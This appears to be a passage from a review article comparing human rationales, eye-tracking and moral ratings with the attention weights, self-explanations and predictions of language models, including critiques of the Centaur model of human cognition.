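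In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) report an F1 of 0.5 to 0.6 for agreement between these groups on film reviews. Annotators marked about 30% of the words, so two people marking that many at random would score about 0.3. Each group had only one annotator per text, so the figure mixes differences between groups with ordinary differences between individuals. Whichever causes the disagreement, one person's highlights can't be treated as the correct answer.

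### 15,000 highlighted reviews

For *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) had three online workers judge each of 5,000 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neither and highlight the words that indicated their choice, which produced 15,000 sets of highlights. In a pilot, eight people tried both highlighting as they read and highlighting after reading the whole review. They agreed slightly more when they read first (73% against 69%), so the main study used that method, which also made the highlights more clearly a report after the fact.

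Three annotators each labeled one lukewarm review differently. The person who called it positive highlighted "go for it", the person who called it negative highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere", and the third chose "neither". People also differed in how much they highlighted, with some marking only the strongest words and others marking whole sentences.

Sen and colleagues compared these highlights with attention weights, the numbers that some networks use to decide how much each word contributes to a summary of the text. Their measure of overlap, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen word that the person left unmarked. With $a$ for the weights, $i$ for a highlighted word and $j$ for an unmarked one,

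$$\text{AUC} = P(a_i > a_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(a_i = a_j)$$

Suppose a person highlights only "superb" in "The soup was superb", and a network gives the four words weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. "Superb" has a higher weight than two of the other three words, so the AUC is 0.67. Random weights would give an average AUC of 0.5.

The study tested three kinds of network. The one-way network processes the review from beginning to end, and the two-way network processes it in both directions. The third selects some of the words and classifies the review from those alone. The networks' overlap figures come from comparisons with one person at a time.

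| | Overlap, 50-word reviews | Overlap, 100-word reviews | Overlap, 200-word reviews | Accuracy, 50 words | Accuracy, 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Two-way network | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| One-way network | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Word-selecting network | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

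On 50-word reviews, the two attention networks were almost equally accurate, but the two-way network's weights matched people's highlights much better. Its overlap rose to 0.79 for the words that all three annotators marked, about five per review.

The two-way network's overlap with people is nearly as high as people's overlap with each other, but the scoring favors the network. People either highlighted a word or didn't, so many pairs of words tie when two people's highlights are compared, and each tie counts as half. The network's weights are graded and rarely tie. If people had graded every word, their overlap with each other would probably have been higher.

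The two-way network's advantage also disappeared in longer reviews. At 200 words, its overlap was 0.61 and the one-way network's was 0.60, and the two were equally accurate. Sen and colleagues say that similarity to people falls as reviews get longer, but the one-way network's overlap stayed low at every length.

Two other comparisons on 50-word reviews also favoured the two-way network. Adjectives made up about 6% of the text, but 24% of the words that all the annotators marked and 23% of the words with the network's highest weights. (The paper gives 2% for the text, but its figures for the whole text add up to only 32%.) In negative reviews, people marked one positive word for every five negative ones, and the two-way network chose them in almost the same ratio. The one-way network chose more than two positive words for every negative one.

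### What attention weights measure

To interpret these results, one has to know what a high attention weight means. In the two attention networks, a recurrent layer first produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. The network then gives each vector a score and turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ in the same way that it turns answer scores into probabilities. The classifier receives only the weighted average:

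$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Each weight applies to a vector that contains information about more than one word. In "superb soup", the vector for "soup" also reflects "superb", so a high weight on "soup" may be how "superb" affects the answer. This could explain part of the one-way network's low overlap. In that network, the vector for a word reflects only that word and the ones before it, so later vectors often contain more of the evidence.

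Different attention weights can also produce the same answer. If the vectors for "superb" and "delightful" are nearly identical, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes $c$. In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported that very different weights often led to the same prediction and that the learned weights usually did not match gradient-based importance scores. They concluded that attention is not explanation.

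Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that finding another set of weights with the same result does not disqualify the original set. Sen and colleagues report that Wiegreffe and Pinter found the learned weights reflected a meaningful relationship between words and predictions, which an adversary could not easily imitate. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) report in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* that Wiegreffe and Pinter also found fixed weights worked as well as learned ones on some datasets. The learned weights are unlikely to have been essential to the answers on those datasets.

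Both sides can be right because they set different standards for an explanation. By either standard, attention weights alone are not enough to establish which words a network relies on. Sen and colleagues accept that the weights are not faithful and claim only that they can resemble human explanations. Their results support that claim for short reviews and bidirectional networks.

In the word-selecting network, by contrast, the classifier receives only the selected words, so those words are sufficient for its answer. But its choices matched people's less closely than the two-way network's weights did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-selecting network, because the researchers tuned it to pick about as many words as people did, and its selections, like highlights, only mark each word as chosen or not. Still, anyone choosing between the two methods by how human their words looked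 would have picked the two-way network's weights, which have the weaker link to the answer.

### Where readers look

Eye tracking doesn't require people to report their reasons, so they can't invent them. But readers also look at words that are less relevant to the judgment. In one sentence from Zhao and colleagues, "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", readers spent 33% of their time on "mesmerizing" but also 23% on "achieves", which is much less informative about whether the film is good.

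People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict, whatever they are trying to decide. Gaze therefore shows where reading takes effort. Readers may spend little time on a short word such as "not", even when it reverses the meaning. Rereading may be more informative. In this sentence, 43% of the rereading time went to "mesmerizing".

Three studies compared gaze with attention weights and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) tracked the gaze of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions about them. The researchers compared the time readers spent on each word with the attention weights of two older kinds of network and of XLNet, a transformer (the design behind BERT and large language models).

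XLNet was the most accurate, at 91%, compared with 84% for the recurrent network and 83% for the other older network. But the recurrent network's weights were slightly closer to human gaze than XLNet's, a statistically significant difference. The two older networks also did better on plots where their weights were closer to human gaze, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.72 between similarity and the number of copies of the network that answered correctly. For XLNet, the correlation was only 0.16 and could easily have been due to chance.

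We can conclude little from the missing correlation for XLNet, because nearly all its copies answered nearly all the questions correctly, so their performance barely differed. Sood and colleagues had also chosen the plots by whether they were easy or hard for the older networks. The finding that the most accurate model had less human-like weights is more useful, though it comes only from XLNet's last layer.

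Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, found that how closely a model's attention matches human gaze depends heavily on which layers are measured. They used gaze recordings of 12 native English speakers reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. Average attention weights from BERT's last layer had little or no relation to gaze. Attention flow, which traces the weights through every layer to estimate how much information from each word could reach the top, matched gaze much more closely.

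The recordings include some of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once from ordinary reading and once from readers looking for stated relations, such as who founded a company. The table gives correlations with gaze for 48 of these sentences, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The E-Z Reader is a model of eye movements that psychologists built for reading in general, not for a particular task.

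| Compared with human gaze | Ordinary reading | Reading for the task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rarity of each word | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning BERT on the task did not make it match people doing the task more closely. Much of the match seems to come from general properties of language, since word rarity alone matched people's gaze almost as well as the E-Z Reader did. People's gaze in the two conditions correlated at 0.72, so the task changed their reading only moderately. The film-review recordings are an even weaker test of task effects, because people read the sentences normally and rated the film in only 47 of 400, according to Zhao and colleagues.

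Brandl and colleagues also fed words to fine-tuned BERT models one at a time, starting with those people had looked at longest, and measured how quickly the models became confident in the correct label. On film reviews, this order worked no better than the E-Z Reader's order. Importance scores from small networks trained only on the task gave the most effective order, although they matched human gaze less well than attention flow did. The words people look at longest are evidently not always the ones that help a model most.

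Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reached a more positive result in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*. They used 800 questions from English exams for Chinese students. People saw each question before reading the passage, then chose from four answers. BERT and two similar transformers, trained on the same task, averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 78% for people.

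Each of these transformers gives every word 144 attention weights, 12 in each of 12 layers. Zou and colleagues used linear regression to find the combination of weights that best predicted how long people looked at each word. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with actual reading times even before the models were trained on the task. Training improved the predictions for questions about details but not for questions about the passage as a whole. For an older recurrent network, the correlation was only about 0.1.

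The researchers then found that word length, rarity and position on the screen all predicted reading time. A word's relevance to the question also helped predict it, mainly by affecting how often people went back to the word. After the researchers removed the effects of all these factors, the attention weights still had a correlation of about 0.2 with the remaining variation in reading time.

Similarly, the transformers' lower layers responded to basic properties of words, and their upper layers responded to the question only after training on the task. This helps to explain the other two studies' results. Sood and colleagues used only the last layer, where relevance to the question matters most, while gaze mostly reflects properties that the lower layers capture. Brandl and colleagues combined the layers without fitting anything to human data, whereas the regression could use whichever of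 the 144 weights resembled gaze.

Most participants in Zou and colleagues' study had learned English as a second language. Among native speakers, relevance to the question had a weaker effect on gaze, and training models on the task improved their predictions of gaze only slightly. Skilled readers may absorb the crucial words without spending extra time on them. If so, gaze is least informative about which words the best readers rely on.

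The same study also tested more directly which words people need. Other participants picked up to five key words per passage, and a new person answered the question using only those words. These new participants got 75.9% of detail questions and 67.6% of general ones right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the key words were often enough. Some of this success may have come from the questions and options, so a fair baseline would be people's accuracy without any words from the passage.

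### Asking a language model which words it used

Researchers can ask a large language model, as they can ask a person, which words mattered to its answer. They can then compare the words it lists with importance scores and human rationales, and remove those words to see whether the answer changes.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares the words people mark as the reason for a label with the words models name. In one example, the premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis is about ten children. People marked "five" and "ten" as the reason for the label "contradiction". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", and Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", neither of which explains the contradiction.

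The first test of the open models failed because they performed so poorly at the task. They labelled between 31% and 38% of SNLI pairs correctly, about what guessing would give. Two of them kept the same label for every pair even when Fayyaz and colleagues masked the entire text. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models on 5,000 pairs and repeated the test. The table shows how often masking different words changed the label, using the better of two gradient-based methods for each model.

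| Words masked | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the model named | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Words with the highest gradient-based scores | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Human rationale | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking the named words had less effect than masking random ones. This may be partly because the models did not always follow instructions. They sometimes named too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask. Even so, the named words were a poor guide to what these models relied on.

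Across the three models and three datasets, masking the human rationale changed the label more often than masking the words with the highest importance scores in seven of nine cases, equally often in one and less often in one. So after training, these models relied on many of the words that people consider important. This is some of the best evidence of agreement between models and people, because it comes from changing the words. It doesn't rule out that the models also used other, less legitimate evidence.

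Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how well each set of words matched the human rationales. After fine-tuning, in seven of nine cases, the words picked out by gradient-based scores matched better than the words the models named. Before fine-tuning, the words that the three open models named on a fact-checking dataset matched less well than random words. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo only by asking it to name words, and its words matched better than random ones on all three datasets.

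Brandl and Eberle found nearly the opposite. They asked four open models to classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour, and then to name the words that supported the label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

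If two annotators each mark 30% of the words at random, they will agree on 58% of them, mostly by leaving the same words unmarked. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so agreement on 80% of the words would give a kappa of about 0.52. On English film reviews, the words that three of the models named had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with human rationales, and those that the fourth named had a kappa of 0.32 to 0.35. Importance scores showed almost no agreement with people. Masking the named words lowered the models' confidence about as much as masking the words with the highest importance scores.

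The studies used different tasks and scoring methods. Brandl and Eberle's method often gave its highest scores to words in the instructions, such as the question, so it may have been a poor way to rank words in the review. They also asked for reasons only when the model's answer was correct. Film reviews are an easy case, because a model asked for reasons can recognise "superb" as praise whether or not that word determined its label.

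They add that most of the models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But for one set of reviews, they compared the models with the majority view of about eight annotators, while the human figure of 0.5 to 0.6 comes from comparing individual annotators from different groups. A majority view has fewer personal quirks, so it is easier to match. The models also needed a limit on how many words they could pick. Without one, they picked about 80% of the words in a review, whereas people marked about 30%.

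In a larger study, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) looked at whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same words. They collected over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two Llama models, with about five explanations for each answer. They ranked the words of each question by how much they contributed to the answer, did the same for each explanation, and compared the rankings.

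With LIME scores, the average correlation between the rankings was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. With a version of integrated gradients, it was between 0.39 and 0.46. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a consistent explanation did not indicate a correct answer. Training the models to prefer consistent explanations raised the correlation, but gains under one scoring method did not appear under the other, so the training may have taught the models to satisfy a particular measure.

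An explanation can be true even if the correlation is low. It has to cover several parts of a question, so it will depend on more words than a one-letter answer does. Admoni and colleagues' measure also doesn't account for the explanation's content. A model could correctly write that "windy" determined its answer even if other words had more influence on how it phrased the explanation.

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing models' explanations improved these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Larger models in two open families gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

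Individual words helped little in a similar test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three open models would answer a second question about the same SQuAD passage. The table shows how each kind of explanation of the first answer changed the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Change in correct predictions (points) |
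|---|---|
| Most important word or short phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The result for single words is unsurprising, because a word that matters for one question is often irrelevant to the next. Written reasoning produced a large gain, but one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the others. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

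Researchers still disagree about how far to trust these reports. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models deciding whether two records describe the same thing and found importance scores substantially more reliable than the models' own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no special access to how they reached an answer, because they generate the explanation by the same process as the answer, but also that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had much the same difficulty explaining their choices, so a model that names the wrong words is similar to people in that respect.

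### Training models on human rationales

If models sometimes rely on the wrong words, developers could try teaching them which words people consider important. One method, attention regularisation, adds a penalty during training when the model's attention weights differ from the human rationale. With $L_c$ for the ordinary penalty for wrong labels and $L_r$ for the new one, training minimises

$$L = L_c + \lambda L_r$$

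where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention weights. Several earlier studies had reported that this improved accuracy, especially with little training data.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained some models to put attention on randomly chosen words, avoiding the human rationale wherever possible. Earlier work had left out this comparison. On sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, training attention on random words often improved accuracy about as much as training it on human rationales.

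The researchers suspect that the extra penalty acts as noise that stops a model from memorising its training examples. To check this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could succeed only by memorising. Models trained in the ordinary way began to memorise the examples, but models trained with either attention penalty did not.

The training changed the attention weights but had little effect on SHAP scores, which estimate each word's contribution from how the output changes when words are missing. This supports Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention. A developer can make a model's attention weights look more human without making the model rely more on the words that people rely on. However, SHAP may have missed some subtle changes.

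Human rationales did help when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending every sentence with an exclamation mark in positive reviews and a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the opposite punctuation. The table shows F1 scores for BERT with one form of the penalty.

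| Attention training | Half the training reviews altered: normal test | Half altered: opposite punctuation | Three quarters altered: normal test | Three quarters altered: opposite punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Human rationales | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

When three quarters of the training reviews had altered punctuation, human rationales raised BERT's score on normal reviews from 0.55 to 0.83. The random words barely helped, even though they never included the telltale punctuation and so also directed attention away from it. The benefit must have come from directing the model to words that express the opinion.

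But BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time it conflicted with the words. DeBERTa, a newer model, did somewhat better. With three quarters of the reviews altered and another form of the penalty, human rationales raised its score on opposite punctuation from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random words. Human rationales helped these models learn to use the right words, but the models still relied on punctuation.

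## Models that predict people's ratings and choices

Some researchers want a model to reproduce people's answers, including their mistakes. Such a model could replace volunteers when a psychologist tests a questionnaire, or predict what a participant will do next in an experiment. A good score means only that the model's answers agree with people's, and doesn't show which words that agreement depends on.

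### Moral ratings before and after a small edit

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, which encouraged the idea that models could replace some human participants.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model did well because the wording of the scenarios was familiar from its training text. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by editing a few words in each, sometimes just one letter. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the edited versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).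 Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One of them, which the paper calls "GPT-4", was actually GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o.

| Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
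| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o mini's never did, which is a clear case of overstability.

The next table gives each model's correlation with people on both sets of scenarios. For each rater, it also shows how closely scores for the edited scenarios followed scores for the originals, and the average size of the change.

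| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, edited | Correlation between own original and edited ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The correlations on the original scenarios are less impressive than they look, because a model only has to tell good acts from bad ones to match people. These scenarios describe acts that are clearly good or clearly bad, such as helping a neighbour or shaking a baby, and none of them got an average human rating between −1.96 and 2.40. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people. The edited scenarios are much harder because people's ratings of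 them are more mixed.

Llama and Centaur responded to the edits more than the two OpenAI models did. Their correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 were not significantly different from people's 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. But Schröder and colleagues did find a difference from people when they fitted lines predicting edited ratings from original ones. Separate lines for people and for each model fitted significantly better than a shared line.

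Some of the edits are bizarre, such as one in which Person X closes the elevator door on an "elderly mosquito". The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors, so a model had less reason to take this for a slip and rate the familiar scenario instead. The marathon edit isn't strange, because running the course is the normal way to win, but GPT-4o mini still rated it −3.90. However, the paper's title is too broad for the evidence, because none of the four models was a reasoning model or among the strongest available even in 2025.

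### Centaur's training and results

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's responses in psychology experiments. They named the resulting model Centaur. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, with each participant's session written out in English. A typical session starts with the instructions and then lists, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The researchers trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

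They measured its predictions by the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(c_i)$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the participant actually made. Lower is better. With two options, guessing scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models, which are small mathematical models that psychologists have built for particular kinds of task.

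| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. The gap is modest, but Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment, even though each of those models was designed for one kind of task. In the test with a new cover story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships from the training data.

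Centaur made each of these predictions with the real participant's earlier choices as input. Musslick (2025) distinguishes this from generating a whole sequence of choices without any human choices as input. A model can predict the next choice well and still fail to produce plausible behavior on its own.

Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur make its own choices in three kinds of experiment. In one, participants choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78. In another, Centaur reproduced the range of strategies found among participants as well as the average. In the third, participants predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial player. Like the participants, Centaur predicted people's moves more accurately (64% correct) than the artificial player's (35%).

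Centaur did about as well on the edited moral scenarios as the Llama model it came from, so training on ten million choices gave it no clear advantage there. The moral ratings are a counterexample to the paper's claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behavior in "any experiment expressible in natural language".

### Predicting a choice without reading the task

It is often possible to predict someone's next choice without knowing what the experiment is about. Suppose a participant presses one of two keys on each trial and repeats the previous key 80% of the time. A program that always gives the previous key a probability of 0.8 will score

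$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$$

which is much better than the 0.69 for guessing. The program doesn't need to know whether the keys stand for slot machines or spaceships. It could even beat a cognitive model that describes how people learn from rewards but leaves out their habit of repeating themselves.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with either the task or people's earlier choices removed from the text. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when the task was removed. On other tasks, it did worse than cognitive models when the earlier choices were removed. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

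In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best.

| Text given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| Trials without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Trials with a misleading instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instruction was to always answer "J", but Centaur continued to predict people's actual choices. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the task would have obeyed this instruction, and would have performed at about chance level without instructions. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

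Both expectations seem too strict. Centaur has to predict what a participant did, and the text shows that participant pressing other keys on trial after trial. A person making the same prediction would soon stop expecting "J" too. The first trial would be a fairer test because no earlier choices contradict the instruction, but Liu and Ding don't report it separately.

Removing the instructions also leaves plenty of information about the task. In the text of one Psych-101 experiment, the participant sees a big black square, presses C, and learns that the correct category is R. After a few such trials, most readers would realise that the participant is learning to sort shapes.

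The result with only the keys is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because that text contains nothing about the task. The order of the choices was enough for Centaur to beat the cognitive models on two tasks. But on all four tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using more than the order of the choices.

### Hiding what participants saw

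In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet separated these sources of information across many more experiments. They divided each session into instructions, stimuli (what the participant saw), feedback (what happened after each choice) and choice history. They removed these parts in stages from 32 experiments and analysed the 27 in which every response was a choice from a fixed set of options.

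They tested eight smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur itself. They had fine-tuned these models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. The smaller models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments about as well as their copy of Centaur did, which makes them a reasonable substitute, but Centaur may still use the text differently.

The study measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives each removal. If $k$ is the number of options, guessing scores $\ln k$, and the share that survives is

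$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, if there are two options and the score worsens from 0.45 to 0.49, $R$ is $0.20/0.24$, or about 0.83. $R$ is 0 if the model does only as well as guessing on the altered text, and negative if it does worse.

| Text given to the models | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
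| Stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 |

In the last two rows, the text also included a minimal statement of the available options. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback for 75.7%, and removing the rest of the trial descriptions for 11.7%.

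The first step supports Liu and Ding's finding that these models can do without most of the instructions. The later steps limit the criticism considerably. Hiding what the participants saw removed the models' whole advantage over guessing, so the models were not predicting choices only from earlier choices. Oh and Gobet accept Xie and Zhu's result for the two tasks in which choice history alone was enough. Their own set includes both tasks, but they found that the result does not hold on average.

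The negative values need some caution. A model that had only lost information could guess and score 0, so these models must have made confident but wrong predictions. They had never seen text like "You see a shape" in training, which raises the same problem as Hooker and colleagues' damaged photographs. To measure how much the choice history can predict, researchers would have to train a partial-input model on choice histories alone.

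All four versions of the text kept the choice history, so the experiment shows that the history was not sufficient for these models, but not how necessary it was. When Xie and Zhu removed it, Centaur did poorly on some tasks. The two studies are compatible if these models use both the stimuli and the earlier choices.

The 12.5% for instructions also depends on the order of removal. The researchers removed the instructions while the trials were still intact, so the trials could make up for much of what was missing. For the same reason, leave-one-out gives "superb" a low score when "delightful" is still in the review.

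In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials was arbitrary. Shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, participants chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions. A model that simply followed recent keypresses would have been sensitive to order in both experiments, so the results are good evidence against this simplest shortcut, though only from two experiments.

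### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur predicts choices from the right information, it may not explain them. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it leads toward a "model of behavior *sans* cognition". They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, computer models of the mind that specify mechanisms such as how memories become easier or harder to retrieve. Such models rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the training data. This is a fair point about the training method, and it means we can learn little from Centaur's success about why people behave as they do.

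Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did not do the same experiment. Many participants looked at pictures and pressed keys, often under time pressure, whereas Centaur received a written account. The researchers suggest giving people the written version too. Without that comparison, Psych-101 can't show whether people and Centaur rely on the same words, because it contains many words that no participant read.

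In a second comment, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), the same group argues that Centaur does one task rather than 160. It reads the start of a story about an experiment and predicts how the story continues. This describes the training well, but it is less conclusive than they suggest, because predicting the story may require different processing for different experiments. The shuffling test suggests that it sometimes does.

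In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance, which they call the ascription fallacy. They gave other language models information about the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards, but did not fine-tune them on it. Some of these models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. So a good match on this task doesn't require training on human choices, let alone a human-like mechanism. But this is only one task, and in Binz and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning improved Llama's predictions in every experiment.

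Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, did not answer questions about Liu and Ding's findings before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the criticism shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider project. Orr and colleagues note that Binz and colleagues had already toned down their claims. A 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published paper calls such a model a first step toward a unified theory.

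The best argument for Centaur is that it can help researchers find explanations, even though it isn't an explanation itself. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this using an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. A simple mathematical model of this strategy fitted people's choices much less well than Centaur did (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

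They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the simple model had missed. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favored it. When the researchers changed the simple model to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, its score improved to 71.7, about as good as Centaur's. Centaur's predictions had helped them find a theory that a person can read and test.

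Even critics who accept this use have reason to care about shortcuts. If Centaur had predicted these choices from participants' habit of pressing the same key, the researchers could not have learned anything about how people weigh expert opinions from the gap between it and the simple model. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much a theory could improve. They think their ablation results support this use, but only for experiments like those in the training data.

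On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models predicted people's responses better than an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Psych-101. Larger models did better on these experiments, although size had made little difference on the familiar ones.

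## Whether giving human answers shows human-like reasoning

Psychologists can use Centaur's predictions without assuming that it thinks as the participants did. It takes a longer argument to conclude that a model reasons like a person because it answers like one:

1. The model gives the answers that people give.
2. People reach those answers by using certain words in certain ways.
3. The best explanation for the match is that the model uses the same words in the same ways.
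4. The model therefore reasons as people do.

### Equal scores and equal answers

A model can have the same score as people without giving the same answers. If a person and a model each get 90% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on 18% of the questions. On the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used, people and models had similar overall scores but had trouble with opposite versions.

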